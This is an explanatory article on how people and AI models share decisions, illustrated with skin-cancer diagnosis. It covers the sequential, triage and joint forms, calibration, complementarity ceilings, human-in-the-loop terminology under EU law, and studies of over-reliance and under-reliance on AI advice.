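# Sequential, triage-based and joint decision-making by humans and AI, and how their complexity differs

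## What it means for a person and a model to share a decision

Human–AI decision-making is the study of how people and machine learning models can work together on a judgement, such as a medical diagnosis or the review of a suspicious document. A machine learning model is a program that engineers fit to past examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperation as a person and a model working as one team on decisions in a shared task, towards a shared goal. This definition does not specify who goes first, whether either party sees the other's answer, or who has the authority to give the final answer.

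### Classification, probability and loss

Much of the research concerns classification, which means assigning each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a dermatologist might classify a skin lesion in a photograph as "melanoma" or "benign mole". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe a prediction task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible answers, and a loss function. The loss function compares an answer with the true answer and returns a number, zero or greater, for how bad it is. To measure performance, researchers need cases where the true answer is known. For skin cancer, that usually means a laboratory has examined the tissue.

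The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over many cases is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. This loss treats all mistakes alike, but doctors consider some worse than others. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues noticed in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) that dermatologists leaned towards malignant diagnoses. They thought this reasonable, since missing a melanoma is much more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

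A classification model typically produces a probability for each class, say 0.8 for melanoma and 0.2 for benign, and a separate rule turns the probabilities into an answer. The right rule depends on the loss assigned to each kind of error. If every error has a loss of 1, the best answer is the more probable class. If a missed melanoma has a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the best answer depends on the melanoma probability, p. Answering "benign" has an expected loss of 10p and answering "melanoma" an expected loss of 1 − p, so "melanoma" is better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Two clinics that weigh the errors differently can therefore reach opposite answers from the same model output.

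A loss can also measure the error in the probability itself. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if the lesion is a melanoma and 0.64 if it is not.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability p, a share p turn out positive. For example, four in five of the lesions to which it assigns a 0.8 probability of melanoma should be melanomas. Engineers can correct poor calibration after training by adjusting the model's scores to match outcomes on a separate set of cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from score to observed frequency and requires only that the curve never slope downwards.

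Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence will help people find its errors. A model that is right on 85 cases in 100 and attaches a confidence of 0.85 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 15 errors. Finding them takes discrimination, the tendency of confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini, and found that better calibration did not necessarily expose more errors.

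A model's discrimination also matters to the people who work with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An increase of 0.1 in discrimination was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in the margin by which the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two.

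### What each party has to go on

A person and a model can correct each other's errors only if they don't fail on exactly the same cases. The main reason to expect different failures is that they use different evidence. The model draws on a very large stock of examples. The skin-cancer model of Esteva and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Classification for Diagnosis of Skin Cancer* (2019) credits with the major advances in the field, drew on 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases and performed on a par with 21 board-certified dermatologists. Such a model compares the pixels of a new image with regularities across the whole collection. Kawahara and Hamarneh point out in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019) that dermatologists diagnose from the patient's history as well as the look of the lesion. In the consulting room they can also touch it. A doctor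 may also know that a mole has doubled in size since the spring, which no single photograph can show.

A person and a model can make the same errors even when they have different evidence. Cino and colleagues trained five kinds of image-recognition network on a public collection of skin images and found 823 images that all of them misclassified, where chance would have produced at most three. They then asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of these hard images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The doctors' diagnoses were correct 66.2% of the time on the easy images and 29.6% on the hard ones. Some of the hard images were blurred. The doctors also had only the images and some patient data, so the result probably understates what an examination in person would add. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a doctor will catch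 what a model misses. Extra information does not always help either. When the researchers gave their models the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, accuracy hardly changed.

### An invented example and its ceiling

Suppose a doctor and a model each classify the same 100 skin-lesion images as malignant or benign, without seeing each other's answers. These figures are invented:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
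|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| **Model wrong** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model alone scores 85 and the doctor alone scores 80. Any method that picks one of their two answers for each image will be right on the 70 images where both are right and wrong on the 5 where both are wrong. Its choice matters only on the other 25, where the two disagree, and a method that always chose correctly would score 95. Shi and colleagues write this ceiling as the model's accuracy plus the share of cases on which only the human is right, here 85 + 10. Starting from the doctor's accuracy gives the same figure, 80 + 15.

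Getting close to 95 is hard. Tossing a coin on each disagreement would yield 82.5 on average, which is worse than leaving everything to the model. To beat the model, the chooser has to settle at least 16 of the 25 disagreements correctly without knowing which answer is right.

The ceiling depends on how much the errors overlap as well as on the two accuracies. With the model at 85 and the doctor at 80, the ceiling would be 85 if the doctor also failed on every image the model got wrong. In that case the doctor's answers could add nothing. The ceiling would be 100 if the two never failed together. Statistically independent errors would coincide on 3 images (15% of 20%), for a ceiling of 97, so the 5 joint failures in the table are a mild overlap.

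Real counts show how much this varies. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, tabulated right and wrong answers from seven clinical studies, among them one in which 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. Shi and colleagues compared committees of three people with Sonnet on tasks from AI oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Xu and colleagues set majority votes of human raters against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions of knowledge, reading, reasoning and deception. In percentages:

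| Cases | Both right | Only model right | Only human right | Neither right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Knee scans | 61.9 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 5.4 | 94.6 |
| AI oversight tasks | 49.8 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 78.0 |
| Mixed questions | 41.0 | 27.9 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 77.8 |

The results for the knee scans are close to the invented figures. In the other two datasets, the person and the model are both wrong on more than a fifth of the cases, and no way of choosing between them can correct those.

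A person and a model might reach a correct answer that neither gave at first if they do more than choose between their answers. Ferrario and colleagues note that a team that exchanges information can average two numerical estimates, or settle on a class that neither party first proposed. Pooling answers can also correct shared errors in principle, but *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), a study of paired language models, reports that such corrections were negligible in practice. People who reconsider their answers can have a larger effect, for better or worse. In one spinal X-ray study that Campagner and colleagues tabulated, clinicians and AI were both wrong at first in 14 cases, and the clinicians' final answer was right in 10 of them. The clinicians also abandoned 16 answers on which both had been right.

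### Complementarity

A team achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone. In terms of loss, the team's loss must be lower than either individual loss. In the invented example, the team needs at least 86. A doctor who rises from 80 to 83 with the model's help has improved, but the hospital would get more accurate decisions by using the model alone.

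Campagner and colleagues prove that, if the team always keeps an answer on which both parties agree, complementarity holds exactly when the person is right in most of the disagreements where the team sides with the person, and the model is right in most of those where the team sides with the model. Suppose the team follows the doctor in 12 of the 25 disagreements and the doctor is right in 7 of them. The team then gains 7 images on the model's score of 85 and loses 5, finishing at 87. In the other 13 disagreements it follows the model, which is right in 10, so the team gains 10 images on the doctor's score of 80 and loses 3, which also gives 87.

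The condition did not hold in the knee-scan study. In 440 cases the radiologists kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and they were right in 202 of them. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

Complementarity is a narrow standard. Ferrario and colleagues observe that it can be measured only in hindsight, once the truth is known, so it gives a doctor no guidance on the patient in front of them. A team that performs poorly can still meet it by doing slightly better than its members would alone. It also leaves out the time, training and attention needed to achieve the gain, which is a serious omission when one arrangement takes a minute of a specialist's time and another takes ten. Experiments have found complementarity much less often than ceilings like those above might suggest.

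### Older ideas about dividing the work

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than machine learning. In 1951 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts advised the American authorities on the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), lists six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines had five advantages: fast and powerful response, repetitive work, brief storage followed by complete erasure, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. The group cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Models that assess skin lesions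 now perform pattern perception, which the 1951 list assigned to people.

In the report, Fitts and his colleagues were also sceptical of having a machine do the work while a person watches for faults, an arrangement that remains popular. They proposed that machines should, in general, monitor people, because people become bored and inattentive when they have little to do.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) called for a closer partnership. He had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, such as by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. Computers could take over that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. This is still a division of labour, but Licklider expected that in many operations the two contributions would "blend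 together" until no analyst could neatly separate them. He also conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and thought the partnership could last 10 years or 500.

Other researchers treated the choice between person and machine as a matter of degree. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) summarises it, they separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level of automation. A clinic could therefore fully automate measuring a lesion and leave the diagnosis entirely to the doctor. Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on mixed-initiative interfaces also dealt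 with timing. In these interfaces, either the user or the software may take the next step, so the software needs a way to determine when to act and when to ask the user.

Huang and colleagues divide present-day arrangements into three main forms, according to how the cooperation proceeds and who is responsible for the decision. In sequential cooperation, one party contributes first, and the other uses that contribution to give the final answer. In triage, each case goes to either the model or a person, and whichever receives it decides alone. In a joint decision, both parties contribute to a single answer, either through a rule that combines their contributions or through an exchange between them.

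## How the three forms are defined and told apart

Huang and colleagues tell the three forms apart by who makes the final decision, what roles the parties have, and whether they decide independently. In sequential cooperation, the party that contributes first is the assistant and the other is the executor. Either the person or the model can be the executor. They treat triage and joint decisions as equal partnerships, but the parties decide independently only in triage.

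Data labelling, attaching the right answer to each example so a model can learn from it, can follow any of these patterns. In the sequential version, a model proposes a label and a human annotator accepts or corrects it. In the triage version, a separate module sends each item to either the annotator or the model. Joint labelling is rare because it needs a person on every item, but some lawyers use it for legal case matching. A lawyer and a model both mark the key sentences in long documents, and a probabilistic method merges their marks.

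Huang and colleagues also define independence formally. The person's action a_H and the model's action a_M together produce a shared utility U(a_H, a_M), such as the rate of success at the task, and the goal of cooperation is to maximize U. Each party has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. In general, each party's policy can depend on the other's action. When the two work independently, each policy depends only on other factors, such as the task and its constraints.

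This definition is hard to reconcile with their classification of joint cooperation as not independent. The joint methods they describe merge a person's answer with a model's probabilities, with no communication between the person and the model. The two act independently, and only the final answer depends on both. Whether the parties see each other's work is a separate question from whether someone merges their answers.

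### A classification by integration

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) classifies arrangements by how closely the person and the model are integrated, using the running example of a dermatologist looking for melanoma. Under human oversight, the model classifies the image, and the dermatologist accepts its prediction or replaces it with their own. Formally, the overseer's policy is a function that takes the image, the model's prediction and the overseer's expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". Under learning to abstain, an orchestrator assigns each image to the model or the dermatologist. Under learning together, the model explains its classification, the dermatologist corrects the reasoning (about the lesion's size or colour, for example), and the model uses the correction to improve on later images.

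Human oversight corresponds to the sequential form in which the model goes first and the person makes the final decision. Learning to abstain corresponds to triage. Learning together has no exact counterpart. Huang and colleagues would class the dermatologist's corrections as sequential cooperation because they are feedback to a model. The repeated exchange looks more like a joint decision, but it mainly improves the model, whereas a joint decision has to produce an answer for the patient at hand.

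Merged answers are a small part of Punzi and colleagues' scheme because the survey's purpose is to describe how machines learn in human-AI systems. They appear under learning to abstain, in methods that choose a committee for each case, sometimes including the model, and then combine the members' answers. The classification by final decision is more useful to a hospital lawyer who wants to know who was responsible for a diagnosis.

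### The meanings of "human-in-the-loop"

The terminology is confusing, especially "human-in-the-loop". Huang and colleagues use it to mean that a person gives feedback to a model but the model's answer is final. The feedback can come at any stage, from preparing the data to evaluating the results. A dermatologist who labelled training images counts as in the loop under this definition, even if they never meet the patients whose lesions the model classifies.

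Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use the phrase in much the same way. In one of their examples, people can correct a video recommender's choices, but the software weighs their feedback and picks the next video itself. They contrast this with "AI-in-the-loop", in which the person is in control. For example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and the software alerts the physician that the patient has diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or keep it because the pain is severe. Natarajan and colleagues argue that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are actually AI-in-the-loop, and that researchers evaluate them badly as a result. Testing the model's accuracy reveals little about whether the physician's patients do better.

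Machine-in-the-loop and algorithm-in-the-loop are other names for the arrangement in which the algorithm advises and the person decides. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists three principles that Green and colleagues proposed for it. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, should understand its accuracy and their own well enough to adjust how they use it, and should use it without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes. The accuracy principle is easier to meet than complementarity because the team doesn't have to outperform the algorithm alone.

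Some authors use "human-in-the-loop" for this arrangement too. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which deals with risk assessment before criminal trials, the term means that an algorithm recommends and a person makes the final decision. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it means that an expert does the task instead of the AI, which is triage.

In law and safety writing, "human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person can intervene in a system already in operation. EU ethics guidelines from 2019, summarised in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define it as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", but acknowledge that this is often impossible or undesirable. Draft EU rules on the manufacture of medicines also use the phrase. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* explains that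 the rules require qualified staff to check the outputs when a factory uses a language model for non-critical work.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "human oversight" instead. It requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it in use, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14* page, law as amended to July 2026).

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the term "loop" to robotics. A remotely operated machine sends sensor readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. A person who joins that circuit is literally in a loop, but a diagnosis has no such return path. Wilson and colleagues accept the term for interactive machine learning, where people's feedback returns to the model and changes its later answers, but object to it for finished systems, where they think it makes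 oversight sound stronger than it is. They advise asking whether a writer means learning or decision-making, which clears up most of the conflict between the term's machine-learning and legal senses.

### Gates and switches

"Human-on-the-loop" usually means that a person can intervene but does not have to. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and as on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. On the scale of automation levels, the boundary is between level 5, where the computer acts if the person approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time.

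They apply the same terms to EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which is often read as requiring a gate. They read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch and a person prepared to use it, and argue that this can protect people better than a gate where the person approves everything.

The fit is imperfect because, for remote biometric identification such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement is a gate, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses.

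### Three tests

Since the labels are so unreliable, it is safer to describe how an arrangement works. One can do this by the kind of computation involved, as *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) does with a theoretical device called an oracle machine, but three plain questions go a long way:

1. Whose answer stands?
2. Does either party see the other's output before answering?
3. How many answers does each case receive?

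The last question counts provisional answers, so a model's suggested diagnosis counts even if the doctor overrules it.

| Form | Whose answer stands | Sees the other's output first | Answers per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The second party's | Yes, the second party does | Usually two |
| Triage | That of whoever receives the case | No | One |
| Joint, by a combining rule | The merged answer | No | Two, then merged |
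| Joint, by exchange | The agreed answer | Yes, both do | Two or more, then one |

The entry for sequential cooperation includes the word "usually" because an assistant may supply something other than an answer. For example, a model might highlight part of an image, or a person might correct a model's reasoning without giving a diagnosis.

Checking whose answer is final can change how an arrangement is classified. Natarajan and colleagues list fraud detection as a task to automate, but in their description the software flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. If a bank blocks a payment only after an employee has confirmed the fraud, the employee's answer is final, and the arrangement is machine-in-the-loop.

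Asking whether one party sees the other's output on the current case leaves out influence that can carry over from earlier cases. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Over time, the system's predictions change the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger, and the effect persists even when the clinician overrides an alert. A doctor who has worked with a model for years may therefore miss some of the same things the model would, even on an image it has never processed.

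### Hard examples

How to classify a model that gives advice only when its confidence is low depends on who decides the other cases. If the model decides them, the system is triage with a sequential step inside it, because in each low-confidence case the model makes a suggestion and then a person decides. If the model gives no advice on them and a person decides every case, the system is purely sequential. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) studies when an algorithm should advise a person who makes the final decision. A doctor who knows the model's rule for giving advice can infer from the absence of advice that the model's confidence was high, but not which diagnosis it favoured.

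A person can also choose which cases to delegate. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this on the moderation of online comments. Participants searched for comments containing a particular word and looked at how the model handled them. If its predictions seemed trustworthy, they made the word a rule. The system then reported a comment if it contained one of the chosen words and the model predicted that it was toxic. In an experiment with 240 online workers, these rules gave higher precision than the model alone, meaning that a larger share of the reported comments were toxic.

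This is at least partly triage, with a person as the router. The participants saw the model's outputs while writing the rules, but nobody reviewed its answer on each new comment before the system reported it. The study assumed that comments outside the rules would receive no action, so it did not test how well people would have handled them. If a moderator read the model's verdict on a comment and then chose to "delegate" that comment to the model, the arrangement would be sequential, because the moderator would in effect be accepting advice.

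An accurate description of how a person supervises an AI agent has to include what happens when the person does nothing. An AI agent is a system that carries out actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, as well as giving answers. If it has to wait for a person's approval, the arrangement is sequential and the person's decision is final. If it acts unless the person objects within a minute, the arrangement is still sequential, but the model's decision takes effect whenever the person is busy or slow. A supervisor who reads the agent's logs once a week can only give feedback that affects later actions. Baum and Laux class this as a form of human-on-the-loop, but it is human-in-the-loop under the definition that Huang and colleagues use.

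Formal approval may also give a person little influence over the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) uses the researcher Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. The first test correctly identifies the officers as those whose answer stood. To find out how much their authority mattered, one would also need to know how often they departed from the recommendation and whether they were right to do so.

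Averaging two estimates is a simpler case. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of melanoma at 0.3, the model puts it at 0.5, and the clinic records the average, 0.4. If neither saw the other's estimate, this is a joint decision made by a combining rule. If the doctor sees the model's 0.5 and moves from 0.3 to 0.4, the result is the same, but the decision is sequential because the doctor was free to stay at 0.3.

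Averaging becomes triage when the weights vary from case to case and the doctor's weight is always 0 or 1, because the rule then routes each case to either the doctor or the AI. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, built a medical-imaging system that can do both. Its gate assigns weights to the predictions of a clinician and several models, each specialised in a subgroup of patients, and another component merges the weighted predictions. The system can leave one image to the models, pass another to the clinician, and combine the answers on a third. Since it belongs to more than one form, it makes more sense to classify each case than the whole system.

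A breast-screening program might sort mammograms by a risk score and also show the score to radiologists. If the program clears low-scoring scans without a human reading, it uses triage for those scans and sequential cooperation for the rest. If it instead sends low-scoring scans to one radiologist and high-scoring scans to two, radiologists who see the score decide every case. The program is then dividing work only among people, so there is no triage between person and model.

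### Who controls the router

Huang and colleagues describe triage as an equal partnership and expect it to be more balanced than sequential cooperation, where one party may be subordinate to the other. This view has some merit, because in triage neither the doctor nor the model reviews the other's cases, and neither has to confirm the other's answers.

However, they also write that the person must "blindly accept" the model's predictions on every case it does not hand over. Punzi and colleagues call deferral an exclusively machine-side operation. If the model, or a router attached to it, selects the cases that the doctor may decide, the doctor has authority only over those cases.

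Suppose a clinic lets its model decide whenever the model's confidence is at least 0.9, which covers 60 of every 100 lesions. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 0.7, the model decides 85. The doctor's share falls from 40 to 15, although nobody has overruled the doctor on a single patient. The new threshold was set by the clinic's managers, or perhaps by the company that sold them the software, rather than by the model.

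Baum and Laux describe a similar kind of control, which they call anticipatory. People set limits before the system runs, inspect how it behaves, and then revise the limits. They consider this different in kind from checking individual decisions, because it concerns the range of decisions the system may make. If nobody can revise the limits during the system's life, they count setting them as ordinary design. The moderation rules that Lai and colleagues studied give this kind of control to the people working with the model, whereas a threshold fixed by a supplier does not.

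The objection therefore holds against "equal partnership" as a general description of triage. The partners can have equal authority over individual cases while one of them, or an outsider, controls how the cases are divided. Joint decisions face the same objection, since whoever sets the weights in an average can reduce one partner's influence to almost nothing. Control of the router also matters for accountability, which Huang and colleagues find hard to assign in equal partnerships. When the model misses a melanoma, the fault may lie with the model or with whoever set a threshold that kept the case from a doctor.

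### Cooperation and collaboration

In the terminology of Huang and colleagues, cooperation requires a shared goal but no communication. A doctor and a model can cooperate even if neither sees the other's cases. Collaboration is more demanding because it requires two-way communication, shared decision-making and mutual dependence. Huang and colleagues restrict their survey to cooperation and argue that existing methods fall short of collaboration. A conversational search engine, for example, exchanges messages with its user, but the two do not make a decision together. Triage and combining rules often involve no communication. Of the forms in the table above, only a joint decision by exchange could qualify as collaboration.

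Other authors use "collaboration" more loosely. Lai and colleagues call their keyword rules a form of human–AI collaboration. Natarajan and colleagues apply "collaborate" to every AI-in-the-loop system, including one in which a physician chooses a treatment plan from a software-generated list and adapts it. Wilson and colleagues warn that using the term may anthropomorphise the software.

In the treatment list example, the software passes information to the physician, who then decides alone, so this is sequential cooperation. Under the stricter definition, they would be collaborating only if the physician could explain what is wrong with the list, the software could revise it in response, and the two settled on the plan together.

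## Sequential cooperation: one party helps and the other decides

In sequential cooperation, either a person gives feedback to a model (human-in-the-loop) or a model gives advice to a person (machine-in-the-loop). The main difficulty with feedback is getting it into the model. The main difficulty with advice is that people often follow it when they shouldn't and ignore it when they should follow it.

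### How feedback enters a model

A dermatologist's correction helps later patients only if it changes how the model answers. Huang and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into those that train the model on the feedback and those that don't require training.

In training, each correction serves as a new labelled example. If the dermatologist changes "benign mole" to "melanoma", the image and the corrected label join the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the corrected answer more likely. Engineers can do this offline, by collecting a batch of corrections and retraining, or online, by updating the model as corrections arrive. Online training takes effect sooner, but offline training gives engineers more time to catch a bad correction and lets them test the new version before any patient depends on it.

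Training-free methods are usually more efficient. With in-context learning, engineers put a few corrected examples into the prompt, the text that a language model receives with each new case. The parameters stay the same, and the effect ends when someone removes the examples. Model editing changes a small part of the parameters to remove a specific fault, such as a learned association between a surgeon's pen marks and melanoma. Rule learning turns feedback into explicit instructions, such as never answering "benign" for a lesion that has bled. A doctor can read such a rule and object to it, which is much harder with a change to millions of parameters.

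Huang and colleagues note that current methods assume human feedback is always accurate and should be accepted. That assumption is difficult to defend, because the experienced dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues were right on fewer than a third of the hard images. A model that learned from their diagnoses would learn many of their errors. Laboratory results can replace the doctors' opinions for skin lesions, but there is no equivalent test for whether an online comment is toxic.

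A person's input can also affect the model's answer on the current case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, instructed a customised version of GPT-4 to analyse each patient independently before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that the physician's answers influenced the analysis anyway. If so, when the model agrees with a physician, its second opinion is partly based on the physician's own.

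In some systems, the person and the model help each other. The person corrects the model, and the improved model then advises the person on later cases. Huang and colleagues classify these systems as machine-in-the-loop because the person still makes the final decision.

### The order and kind of advice

In the machine-in-the-loop form, the final answer d depends on the case x, the person's own knowledge h and the model's advice a:

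d = δ(x, h, a)

The function δ describes how the person uses the model's advice, a, to reach a decision. A doctor who ignores the advice gives the same answer as without the model, and a doctor who always copies it adds nothing to the model. Designers can't directly control δ, but they can choose what the advice contains and when the person receives it.

The simplest option is to show the doctor the advice immediately, next to the image. This is quick, but it leaves no record of what the doctor would have answered alone. The alternative is to ask for a first judgement, show the advice, and then ask for a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, calls this the judge-advisor system and notes that comparing the first and final answers gives several measures of reliance.

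The weight of advice measures how far a person moves a numerical estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who revises an estimate from 0.3 to 0.4 after seeing a model's estimate of 0.5 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. In the forecasting tasks of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave advice from a personal AI assistant a weight of 0.41 and advice from a human expert a weight of 0.44.

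Asking people for their own judgement before they consult the AI does not necessarily improve the result, though it should encourage independent thought. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult the AI either from the start or after answering on their own. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, up from 75% for the answers the second group gave before consulting the AI. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance, but the AI-first group scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored highest, with 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its abstract. The groups also differed in more than order, since the AI-second group automatically received a summary comparing their answers with the AI's, while the AI-first group had to ask for one.

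Having to ask for AI advice did little to preserve people's willingness to admit ignorance, although it appears to leave them more control. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline questions about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI almost always got them wrong. When no money was at stake, those without AI declined 32% of the questions, and those who could ask for its advice declined 2%. In a nearly identical experiment where the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiments measure how people respond to an available answer, not how useful AI advice normally is.

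### A short list instead of one answer

A model can also offer several candidate answers. Conformal prediction, for example, produces a prediction set, a list that contains the true answer with a probability chosen in advance. To produce lists of possible diagnoses, engineers first score how well the true diagnosis fits each case in a separate labelled collection. They then find the cutoff that, say, 95% of these scores pass, and the list for each new patient includes every diagnosis whose score passes it. Choosing a higher percentage makes the list longer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose disease is either B or D with 95% probability.

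The best length for a list of suggested answers depends on who reads it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two extreme readers: an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. Real doctors fall somewhere between the two. Suppose one system offers two diagnoses and includes the right one 95% of the time, while another offers a single diagnosis that is right 80% of the time. The expert is right 95% of the time with the longer list and 80% with the shorter one, while the guesser is right 47.5% and 80% of the time.

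The 95% is also an average over all patients, so coverage can be much lower for a rare disease. In simulations with photographs of plants and animals, adjusting for class frequency raised the lowest accuracies and only slightly reduced the highest.

Some designs, including the one for several experts in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), require the person to choose from the model's prediction set, which is a list of possible answers. The person makes the final choice, but the model has already ruled out some answers, so a doctor who recognises a disease missing from the list cannot name it. When there are only two classes, such as malignant and benign, a prediction set either gives a single answer or does not narrow the choice.

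### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In the invented example, the doctor scored 80 alone and the model 85, and they disagreed on 25 of the 100 images. Suppose the doctor now sees the model's answers and keeps her own whenever the two agree. On the 25 disagreements, she does the following:

| | Model was right (15) | Doctor was right (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **She switches to the model's answer** | 8 | 4 |
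| **She keeps her own answer** | 7 | 6 |

She corrects 8 of her answers and spoils 4, finishing with 84 images right, which is better than her original 80 but worse than the model's 85. She settles 14 of the 25 disagreements correctly and would need 16 to beat the model.

The 4 correct answers she abandoned are cases of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) extends the term to handing a model decisions it should not make. The 7 correct answers she turned down are cases of under-reliance. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If she had simply trusted the model more, she would have adopted more of its 15 right answers but abandoned more of her own 10. To reduce both, she has to get better at telling good advice from bad.

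Real data are often less favourable. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. At those rates, the doctor in the example would gain about 5 images and lose 2, for a score of 83.

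Under-reliance also limited the kidney specialists in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They included the right diagnosis in their top three for 37.2% of cases alone and 57.5% with GPT-5's help, but GPT-5 alone did so for 77.1%. The specialists rarely gave up a correct answer because of the model.

Other experiments found severe over-reliance. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On the wrong ones, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The initial run of correct suggestions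 may have exaggerated the effect, although a reliable product would give doctors in practice much longer to become complacent.

People can sometimes tell correct AI advice from wrong advice well enough to benefit from it. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists assessed 504 videos of lesions from colonoscopies, and correct advice influenced them considerably more than wrong advice. With the AI's help, they performed better than they did without it and better than the AI alone.

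### When good advice makes a person less accurate

Suppose a doctor starts from an even chance that a lesion is malignant, studies the photograph and raises her estimate to 0.7. The model analyses the same photograph and also reports 0.7. If both relied on the same features, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 0.7. A probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, so if she treats the two estimates as independent, she will multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84. Counting shared evidence twice is called correlation neglect.

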